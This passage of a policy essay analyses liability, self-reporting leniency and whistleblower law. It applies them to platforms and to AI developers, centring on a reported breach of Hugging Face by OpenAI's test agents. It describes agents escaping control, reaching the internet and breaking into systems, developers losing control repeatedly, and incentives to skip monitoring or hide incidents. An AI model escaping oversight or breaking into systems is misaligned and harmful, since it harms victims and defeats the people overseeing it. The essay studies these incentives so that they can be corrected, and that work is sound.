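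In this last case, full liability makes the platform spend too much on detection. At a price of $1,000, the platform loses $8,000 on each harmful advertiser it misses, while society loses only $6,000, which is the $9,000 of harm minus the advertiser's $3,000 gain. The right liability is $7,000, which makes the platform's loss equal to society's. The $2,000 reduction is the profit the harmful advertiser keeps after paying the platform, so it is justified only if that profit counts as a benefit to society.

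Hua and Spier also find that platforms need less liability when users can protect themselves. If buyers on a shopping site understand the risks and can see how hard the site looks for dangerous sellers, they will pay less on a careless site, and liability may be unnecessary. If they can't see its effort, liability is useful even when they understand the risks perfectly. Publishing recall could therefore partly replace liability on shopping sites, but it would do much less for children who underestimate the danger or for bystanders such as Hugging Face.

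In the model, wrongful removals justify the same liability or more, because the revenue a platform loses by blocking safe firms already discourages it from looking for harmful ones. This assumes that the platform's price captures all the value a safe firm gets from joining, so it doesn't apply when honest customers bear much of the loss from wrongful removal themselves.

### How a knowledge rule can punish looking

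American courts faced this problem in the early days of online posting. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared the internet service CompuServe to a library. The company did not edit the material in its forums and had no reason to know about an allegedly defamatory item, so it was not liable.

A rival service, Prodigy, moderated its forums to attract families. In 1994 an anonymous user posted there that the investment bank Stratton Oakmont was a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The bank sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for the post, as a newspaper would be, because it exercised editorial control. Prodigy would have been safer if it had never moderated its forums. Spier and Van Loo recount that the court saw its ruling could discourage moderation but supposed, without economic evidence,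 that the market might reward Prodigy for its family-friendly service.

In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write and protects the service when it removes offensive material in good faith. The law ended the penalty for moderating, but also most of the penalty for failing to moderate.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an online service was protected from liability even after a victim had complained. It reasoned that if notice created liability, a service that investigated its own forums would discover more defamation and face more lawsuits. That is a good objection to basing liability on knowledge, but immunity is not the only solution. Spier and Van Loo argue that courts should ask what a platform is technically and financially able to prevent, not whether it has moderated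 in the past. Under that test, an operator gains no legal advantage by doing nothing.

### Europe's protection for voluntary searches

In the EU, a platform's liability still depends on what it knows. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform isn't liable for illegal material it hosts for users if it doesn't know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. For damages claims, the platform can also lose this protection if it knows facts that make the illegality apparent. A sufficiently precise complaint counts as knowledge. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what they host.

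The older EU rule, from 2000, had no equivalent of Section 230's protection for moderators. According to research cited by Lefouili and Madio, this gave platforms a perverse incentive not to monitor. The EU's highest court confirmed the risk of monitoring in 2011, when it ruled in L'Oréal v eBay that a platform could acquire knowledge of illegal activity through its own voluntary investigation.

The Digital Services Act now provides that a platform doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. But if the search finds an illegal advertisement, the platform must remove it promptly or risk liability for it. Searching therefore still creates work that a competitor avoids by searching less. The Act's separate duty to assess risks, which the Commission is enforcing against Meta, reduces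 that advantage for the largest platforms.

It is also unclear whether a classifier's score counts as knowledge of a violation. An operator with calibrated scores might know that about 900 of 1,000 advertisements are fraudulent without knowing which ones. If liability requires knowledge of specific violations, the operator might be able to run all 1,000 without being liable.

Copyright law offers a way to make liability depend on what a platform knows without rewarding ignorance. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that filters uploads and removes other material when a copyright holder complains. It recommends that large platforms no longer be protected from liability merely because they respond to complaints. A regulator would instead penalise a platform that had to remove too large a share of its material after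 complaints, since that suggests its filter misses a lot. Copyright holders who sent inaccurate complaints would also be penalised, because false complaints would otherwise make a good filter look bad.

This works for copyright because rights holders search for copies themselves. It would work less well for private chatbot conversations, which nobody outside sees.

### Reporting child abuse material without having to search

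Under the American reporting law for child sexual abuse material, a provider's liability can depend heavily on whether it chooses to look, because the law fines knowing and wilful failures to report but not failures to search. Since 2024, the maximum fine for a provider with at least 100 million monthly users has been $850,000 for the first such failure to report and $1 million for later ones.

In 2023 Meta's services sent more than 30 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, while Apple sent 267. Apple encrypts its messages, which explains some of the difference, but WhatsApp also encrypts messages and still sent about 1.4 million reports. Apple's services very likely had more of this material than Apple reported, but someone who sees only the counts may think they are cleaner than Meta's.

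Apple had a respectable reason for searching less. In 2021, it announced a plan to scan photos being uploaded to iCloud, but dropped it after security experts warned that governments could misuse the technology.

Congress also has a constitutional reason not to require searches. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies acting on their own. If the law compelled providers to search, judges might treat them as government agents and exclude what they found from criminal trials, which could lead to fewer convictions.

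### Wilful blindness

When liability depends on what a company knew, the company can't always escape it by avoiding the facts. The US Supreme Court set out a test for this in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe it is highly probable that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. The defendant's subsidiary had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention the copying. The Court treated this as equivalent to knowing about the rival's patent.

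An operator that cancelled a study of its classifier's misses because the first results looked bad might well meet this test. An operator that never commissioned a study probably wouldn't, because the Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The banking regulators' version would cover more operators, because reckless disregard can be enough to meet it.

Knowing about a problem in general may also not be enough to make an operator liable. When Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeit jewellery, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that eBay would have to know about particular listings, and not just that many of the Tiffany goods on its site were fake. The court added that a service may not deliberately avoid learning about infringement, which is called wilful blindness, but eBay had spent millions of dollars a year on detection and had removed the listings Tiffany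 reported. The wilful blindness rule therefore covers the most blatant avoidance, but not an operator that chooses a small detection budget.

### When banks report too much

Heavy penalties for misses can cause over-reporting. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Előd Takáts, 2011) models a bank that monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the government. Investigators have limited time, so they rely on the bank to identify the worst cases. If the fine for missing a launderer is too high, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that are only slightly suspicious. If it reports every transaction, investigators learn no more about which ones to pursue than if it had reported none.

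Suppose filing a report costs the bank $100, reading it costs investigators $900, and a report on a real launderer prevents $100,000 of harm. A report then benefits society on balance only when the chance of laundering is above 1 percent. If the bank's expected penalty for an unreported launderer is also $100,000, the bank will report whenever that chance is above 0.1 percent, because it ignores the investigators' $900.

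Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, either of which could restore the right threshold here. Cutting the expected penalty to $10,000 would be enough, but it would also give the bank less reason to buy good software. A $900 fee per report keeps the full penalty for misses while making the bank consider what its reports cost others.

Takáts notes that as American fines rose, banks filed more reports but prosecutions for money laundering fell. This is consistent with the model, though federal agents also had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found in *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in a year. Typically only about 4 percent of the reports led to a law enforcement inquiry. That figure probably understates how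 useful the reports were, because banks want lighter rules and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank.

A bank can report too much and monitor too little at the same time, so TD Bank's failures don't necessarily contradict this argument. Once a bank has an alert, filing a report is cheap and ignoring the alert is risky. Monitoring billions more transactions is expensive, and regulators may take years to notice that a bank isn't doing it. Higher fines for unreported alerts would make this imbalance worse, whereas a minimum standard for monitoring coverage would reduce it.

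### When an AI agent breaks into someone's system

An AI agent has no legal personality or money, so a victim has to sue a person or company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own bad advice. California has barred a similar defence since January 2026. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

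If a customer's agent breaks into another company, both the customer who gave it the task and the developer that trained it might be liable. Hua and Spier's reasoning suggests holding a customer who asked for the break-in liable first and making the developer pay what the customer can't. If nobody asked for it, the developer can probably prevent the next break-in more cheaply, because it usually has better monitors and logs.

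The Hugging Face breach is simpler because OpenAI both developed the agents and ran them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the breach in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on a California law against knowingly accessing someone else's computer without permission, or causing it to be accessed. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

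The word "knowingly" raises the same problem as other knowledge rules. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and investigated the agents' message board in June. But OpenAI can reply that nobody knew the agents would attack Hugging Face, much as eBay knew about counterfeits in general but not about particular listings. A developer without security tools would have an even better defence, because it would have received no alerts.

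OpenAI's knowledge was also scattered among several teams. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash transactions, a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this when a law requires bad intent. If courts allow it, a company can't avoid liability by failing to pass warnings on.

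LASST may also fail because it wasn't the victim. It claims harm because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the breach instead of doing other work. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it sued because Hugging Face had not. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, which may have discouraged Hugging Face from suing. LASST asks for no damages, only its legal fees and court orders against further break-ins, so a victory might change OpenAI's behaviour without making it pay for the harm.

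California's own suit, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, which the Attorney General filed on 16 November, depends less on what OpenAI knew. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Missing a sign implies carelessness rather than knowledge. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading people about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident.

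Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the risky practices. That could matter far more than the fines. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 losses of control would cost at most $200,000 if each counted as one violation. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be unfair to OpenAI, but pointing to the rest of the industry isn't necessarily a defence, as the tugboat owners learned.

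Other plaintiffs are suing over what chatbots failed to catch. The *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), about a shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT failed to flag or report the gunman's conversations. Florida's suit combines negligence, strict liability and public nuisance claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Courts have not settled which rule applies, so plaintiffs have good reason to combine several.

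The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds a claim of "negligent undertaking", a doctrine under which someone who volunteers to protect others can become liable for doing it carelessly. The doctrine could bring back the problem in the Prodigy case if applied broadly, because a developer with a poor crisis detector might face a claim that a developer with no detector would avoid. Courts could prevent this by also treating the lack of a reasonable detector as negligence.

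### What insurance could add

Suppose a monitor costs a developer $2 million a year and reduces its expected liability for break-ins from $5 million to $1 million. An uninsured developer saves a net $2 million by using it. A fully insured developer whose premium doesn't depend on monitoring saves nothing, so it won't buy the monitor. If the insurer charges $5 million without the monitor and $1 million with it, the developer again saves a net $2 million.

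An insurer that covers harm the classifier missed has to inspect the monitor as an auditor would, but it loses its own money if it is too lenient. It could also compare claims from many developers to learn which monitors work. Compulsory insurance would help where small developers couldn't otherwise pay for the damage from a large break-in.

Insurers have little data on rogue agents, and one widely used model could cause losses at hundreds of customers at once. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. California law forbids insurers to cover losses that a customer causes wilfully, so a developer might lose its cover if it ignored an alert, but not if it never received one. Insurers could counter this incentive to avoid alerts by making good monitoring a condition of the policy.

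No insurer could cover the worst disasters. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests charging developers for the risk of such disasters when their conduct causes a smaller harm. If a $5 million break-in came from conduct that also had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a court could add $10 million in punitive damages. The logic is sound, but a court would struggle to estimate such a small probability, and the extra damages would give developers another reason to hide small incidents.

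### Should liability be broader?

Spier and Van Loo argue that the risks usually cited against broader liability don't justify immunity. These risks, that liability discourages innovation and makes platforms remove too much, should instead affect the amount of damages and the choice between negligence and strict liability. Suppose a post does $40 of harm to outsiders but is worth $15 to users and $30 to the platform. The post should stay up because its total value, $45, exceeds the harm, but a platform liable for the full $40 would remove it. Reducing the damages by the users' $15 makes the platform liable for $25, so it keeps the post. If the post earned the platform only $10, the platform would remove it under either rule, as it should.

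The evidence on how liability affects innovation is mixed. Spier and Van Loo cite a study in which American manufacturers spent more on research as liability rose from low to moderate levels, but less when it became very high. In another study, limits on damages for pain and suffering were associated with fewer patents for medical devices. Both studies suggest that moderate liability can encourage companies to invent safer products, although neither concerns software.

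The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue more generally against product liability. They say lawsuits may add little safety for their considerable cost, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators police them. Spier and Van Loo reply that platforms have no strong safety regulator in the United States, that users can't see the risks well, and that many victims aren't customers at all. Their reply is convincing for fraud and hacking but weaker for controversial speech, because a platform that fears lawsuits may silence lawful users who have no practical way to sue it.

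The case for broad liability is strongest when an AI developer's own agents break into someone else's system. Spier and Van Loo mostly discuss harm by a platform's users, but they call direct liability, where the company itself causes the harm, "the easy economic case". The developer chooses the test, controls the agents and gains from the result, and no lawful users are involved whom it might silence to avoid liability. Under strict liability, the victim also would not have to prove what the developer's monitors should have caught.

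Liability would not remove a company's incentive to hide a break-in that the victim hasn't traced. Much of LASST's evidence comes from reports that OpenAI published or allowed outsiders to write, so a more secretive company would have been harder to sue. Lower penalties for companies that report themselves could offset some of the disadvantage of disclosure.

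## Lower penalties for self-reporting and protection for employees who speak up

A developer that monitors its agents well can pay more in fines than one that doesn't. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 incidents a year, the authorities learn of 5 percent of them, and the fine for each of those is $1 million. The developer pays $5 million. A monitor would cut the incidents to 50 and detect 30 of those. If the authorities learn of all 30, along with 5 percent of the other 20, the developer pays $31 million. Monitoring would halve the incidents but raise the fines sixfold, so the developer would rather not monitor.

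Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, described this problem in companies whose employees break the law. Monitoring deters some offences, which lowers the company's fines, but it also exposes offences that would have stayed hidden, which raises them. When the second effect is larger, heavier fines don't give the company a reason to monitor, because they raise its total fines in the same proportion with or without monitoring. At $10 million per incident, the developer would pay $50 million without the monitor and $310 million with it. Hamdani and Klement similarly conclude that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm may discourage it from monitoring its own people.

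The authorities can learn what a monitor found even if the company never tells them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that investigators can demand a company's records and that its employees may talk. They give the example of the securities firm Princeton Newport, where investigators used the firm's own trading records and recordings of its traders' phone calls. A firm that recorded nothing would have been harder to investigate.

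Only some safety spending has this drawback. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that make misconduct harder from measures that make it more likely to be detected. A stronger sandbox is mainly the first kind, and a monitor that records what agents do is the second. If a developer pays the same fine for every incident the authorities discover, it has good reason to buy the sandbox but may have none to buy the monitor.

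### A smaller fine for companies that confess

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). A company that reports an incident pays the average penalty it would have faced if it had stayed silent, which here is 5 percent of $1 million, or $50,000. The developer with a monitor then pays $1.5 million for the 30 incidents it reports and $1 million for the one the authorities discover themselves.

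| Fine for each incident | Yearly fines without a monitor | Yearly fines with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, reported or not | $5 million | $31 million |
| $1 million, but $50,000 if reported | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $20 million, but $1 million if reported | $100 million | $50 million |

Kaplow and Shavell note two other advantages. The government spends less on investigations because it doesn't have to find the offenders who confess. Those offenders also pay a modest fine for certain instead of risking a large one, which is better for anyone who dislikes risk.

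The $50,000 fine makes monitoring only just profitable for the developer. The monitor saves the developer $2.5 million a year, so the developer won't spend more than that on it. If each incident does $1 million of harm, the monitor prevents $50 million of harm, and society would benefit from it even at a price of $10 million. Raising the fine for silence to $20 million, as in the last row of the table, solves this. Each incident then costs the developer $1 million on average whether it reports or not, so the monitor saves it the full $50 million.

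A reduced fine can be low enough that a company reports the incidents it finds, but still high enough to discourage it from looking for them. Suppose the fine for silence is $1 million, and the monitor's records raise the chance that the authorities discover a hidden incident from 5 to 20 percent. A developer that already has the monitor will report at any fine below $200,000, the expected fine for silence. But if the fine for reporting is $150,000, the developer's total bill with the monitor is $5.5 million, more than it would have paid without one.

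### Fines that depend on whether the company looked

Arlen and Kraakman go further and would impose heavy fines but reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report properly. The reduced fine would still be substantial, because a company that paid nothing would have no reason to consider the harm from its remaining incidents and might run too many risky tests.

The reduced fine equals the harm divided by the chance that the authorities learn of it. With the monitor, the authorities learn of 31 of the developer's 50 incidents, so each fine is about $1.6 million and the fines add up to $50 million, the total harm from all 50 incidents. A developer that had not monitored might pay $20 million for each of the five incidents that came to light, or $100 million in total.

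Like a negligence rule, this system requires a court or regulator to know what good monitoring looks like. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a poorly specified duty is usually better than fining every company alike, since uniform fines may produce no monitoring at all. A duty also makes a company's promise to investigate and report incidents more believable, because after an embarrassing incident the company gains little by keeping that promise unless it would pay more for breaking it.

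*Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, examines a company's decision whether to test for violations. The company must then decide whether to correct any it finds, and a fine that encourages correction can discourage testing.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a developer's monitor has an illegal gap. A test costs $200,000 and a repair $1 million. The authorities would discover an untested gap 20 percent of the time, but 60 percent of the time if a test had recorded it. If the fine is the same whether or not the developer tested, it expects to pay 5 percent of the fine without the test, and 15 percent plus $450,000 for the test and possible repair with it. Testing therefore costs the developer more, whatever the size of the fine.

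Pfaff and Sanchirico propose basing the fine on how hard the company looked for violations. If a developer that hadn't tested paid $10 million and one that tested and repaired the gap paid nothing, skipping the test would cost $500,000 on average and testing would cost $450,000. Regulators often can't see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico consider three substitutes: how the regulator learned of the violation, whether the company disclosed it, and whether the company corrected it. An AI company could exploit these by disclosing trivial incidents while leaving its riskiest tests unmonitored. A regulator that knew the monitor's recall and coverage would have a better measure of effort.

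### What happened when regulators offered leniency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a leniency policy since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own audits can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm.

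The violations that companies reported were mostly small. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared them with the violations the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Companies' own reports were more likely to concern paperwork, such as a missing form, and less likely to concern pollution. The companies weren't necessarily hiding worse violations, since paperwork errors may be common and easy to find. But an overseer who judged the policy by the number of reports would have greatly overestimated what it achieved.

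In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Leniency therefore seems to be a poor substitute for inspections, because companies that don't expect to be caught have little reason to want it.

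Conduct seems to have improved as well. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves later complied better and polluted less. Regulators also inspected them less, which the improvement appeared to justify. But the companies chose whether to take part, so those already planning to improve may have been the most willing to report. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that companies with poor records were the least likely to keep such promises, and that close supervision made companies more likely to keep them. An overseer should therefore be slow to relax inspections of an operator with a poor record just because that operator has started to report its own violations.

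American aviation has a confidential reporting system for individuals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up in 1975, after an airliner crashed on an approach where another airline's crew had narrowly avoided crashing a few weeks earlier. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it in another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

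Many of these reports describe near misses, which a safety agency needs to hear about. The reports reveal hazards such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway, but they can't show how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from confidential reports.

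AI developers would find it harder than pilots to stay anonymous. Only a few companies run the most capable models, so a description of an incident could easily identify the company, whereas thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. A confidential system might work better for the companies' employees, if NASA's method of removing identifying details could hide which member of a large team made the report.

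### Safe harbours and deposits for AI developers

A safe harbour removes or reduces liability for those who meet stated conditions. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest one for AI developers that report safety information, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. They share the worry that, without this protection, a duty to disclose test results might discourage testing. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a safe harbour, but they also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI likewise recommends pilot schemes to encourage early and candid reports.

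The EPA's policy requires a company to disclose a violation before an outsider has found it or probably would have. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably not have qualified for lower penalties, because it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Anthropic would have had a much better case, because it found its agents' break-ins by searching its own records.

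For a voluntary system, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers make a payment before joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Suppose a developer has $100 million on deposit and would lose it for hiding an incident. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, hiding one would cost the developer $5 million on average, and the government wouldn't have to sue to collect the money. But good faith would have to include adequate monitoring, because a developer that could lose its deposit only by hiding incidents it knew about could protect the money by not looking for incidents.

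Developers also need a reason to join. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing other companies' reports on risks and safeguards only with developers that contribute their own. That might attract a small developer more than a leading one, which has less to learn from its competitors. Paying companies for each report would be a stronger incentive but a worse idea because, as Arlen and Kraakman observe, a company could then encourage misconduct and profit from both the misconduct and reporting it.

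A fair objection to leniency is that it excuses harm. If an agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital loses just as much whether or not the developer confesses. Regulators could address this by reducing only the government's penalties, preserving the victim's right to compensation, and making the developer give up any profit. The EPA's policy is fairly close to this, and it denies any leniency for serious harm.

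A reduced fine for self-reporting still leaves the developer with a strong reason to stay silent. Suppose reporting a break-in would cut the fine from $1 million to $50,000 but alert a victim who could claim $5 million. If hidden break-ins have a 5 percent chance of discovery, a court would have to award about $100 million for each one discovered to make staying silent as expensive as reporting. At a 50 percent chance, about $10 million would be enough. A company's employees are often best placed to raise that chance.

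### Why employees change the calculation

Employees can reveal what a monitor found, or that monitoring was inadequate or absent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in October. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing could not slow down without putting the release schedule at risk.

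If that account is right, executives knew the monitors were missing and weighed that gap against the release date, so inexperience is a much weaker explanation than OpenAI's own reports suggest. The account is secondhand, however, and the employees may not have predicted anything like the breach that followed. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the warnings.

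Whistleblower protection alone can make Arlen's problem worse. In the 100-incident example, suppose it raises the chance of exposure for a known but hidden incident to 25 percent. With a $1 million fine and no leniency, a developer that used the monitor and hid its 30 findings would expect to pay $8.5 million, compared with $5 million without a monitor. It might then choose not to run the monitor, so that employees have no findings to reveal. If the fine for a self-reported incident were $50,000, the developer would expect to pay $2.5 million with the monitor and would have no reason to hide anything. Lawmakers should therefore adopt leniency and whistleblower protection together, and also protect employees who report that a monitor is missing.

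### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

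The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed that someone had deleted an agent's logs might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The danger must also be catastrophic, so an employee who knew that a fraud detector missed 60 percent of scams would have to rely on other laws.

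Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

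Even employees the law covers can find retaliation hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said the objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 would help in some disputes like this because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

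European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It usually makes the employer prove that a dismissal was unrelated to the report. Whistleblowers can go public if they have told the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The directive probably helps fewer of the people who run AI monitors than these terms suggest, because most leading Western developers are based in the United States.

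### Paying people to report

Some American financial regulators also pay whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The Treasury runs a similar programme for violations of anti-money-laundering laws. An employee who exposed a bank's failures could receive at least $100 million from a $1 billion penalty.

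Rewards seem to bring in more information. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41 percent of the cases in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. In health care, people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered. Health care also differs in many other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

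A reward based on the fine would achieve little under California's AI law. Thirty percent of the maximum $1 million fine is $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo risked, and the securities programme would pay nothing because it requires a penalty above $1 million. A fixed payment based on how serious the problem was would work better, and it could also reward an employee who revealed a missing monitor before anyone was hurt.

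Rewards might tempt employees to let a small problem grow until reporting it would earn them more, or to go to the government before anyone inside the company could fix it. The securities programme reduces the second risk by treating a tip as if it arrived on the day the employee reported the problem internally, as long as the employee contacts the regulator within 120 days.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

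Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

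The three researchers dispute this. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made people afraid to disagree openly about safety.

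Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on. Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, was then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

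The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reason to stop employees from sharing its designs through private chats, even with an investigator it invited in. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, and it had an obvious interest in controlling what critics of its safety work could learn. The use of disappearing messages may have destroyed the best evidence for either side. An independent reviewer with access to any surviving messages could probably settle more than either side's public statements have.

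California law probably wouldn't protect the three researchers OpenAI fired, even if their account is correct. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explains that the state's whistleblower laws cover reports to the government or within the company, but not to private outsiders. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't cover reports to outsiders, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers.

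The dismissals may affect what other employees are willing to say, whatever the reason for them. An employee who is due to receive $2 million in shares, and sees a 10 percent chance of losing them by talking to an investigator, would face an expected loss of $200,000 for giving a warning that mostly benefits other people. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, but OpenAI would still decide what counted as safety information.

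Lawmakers could remove much of that uncertainty by extending protection to employees who report to accredited auditors, and requiring those auditors to keep trade secrets. OpenAI could still punish an employee who sent model designs to a friend, but not one who told an auditor that a monitor was switched off.
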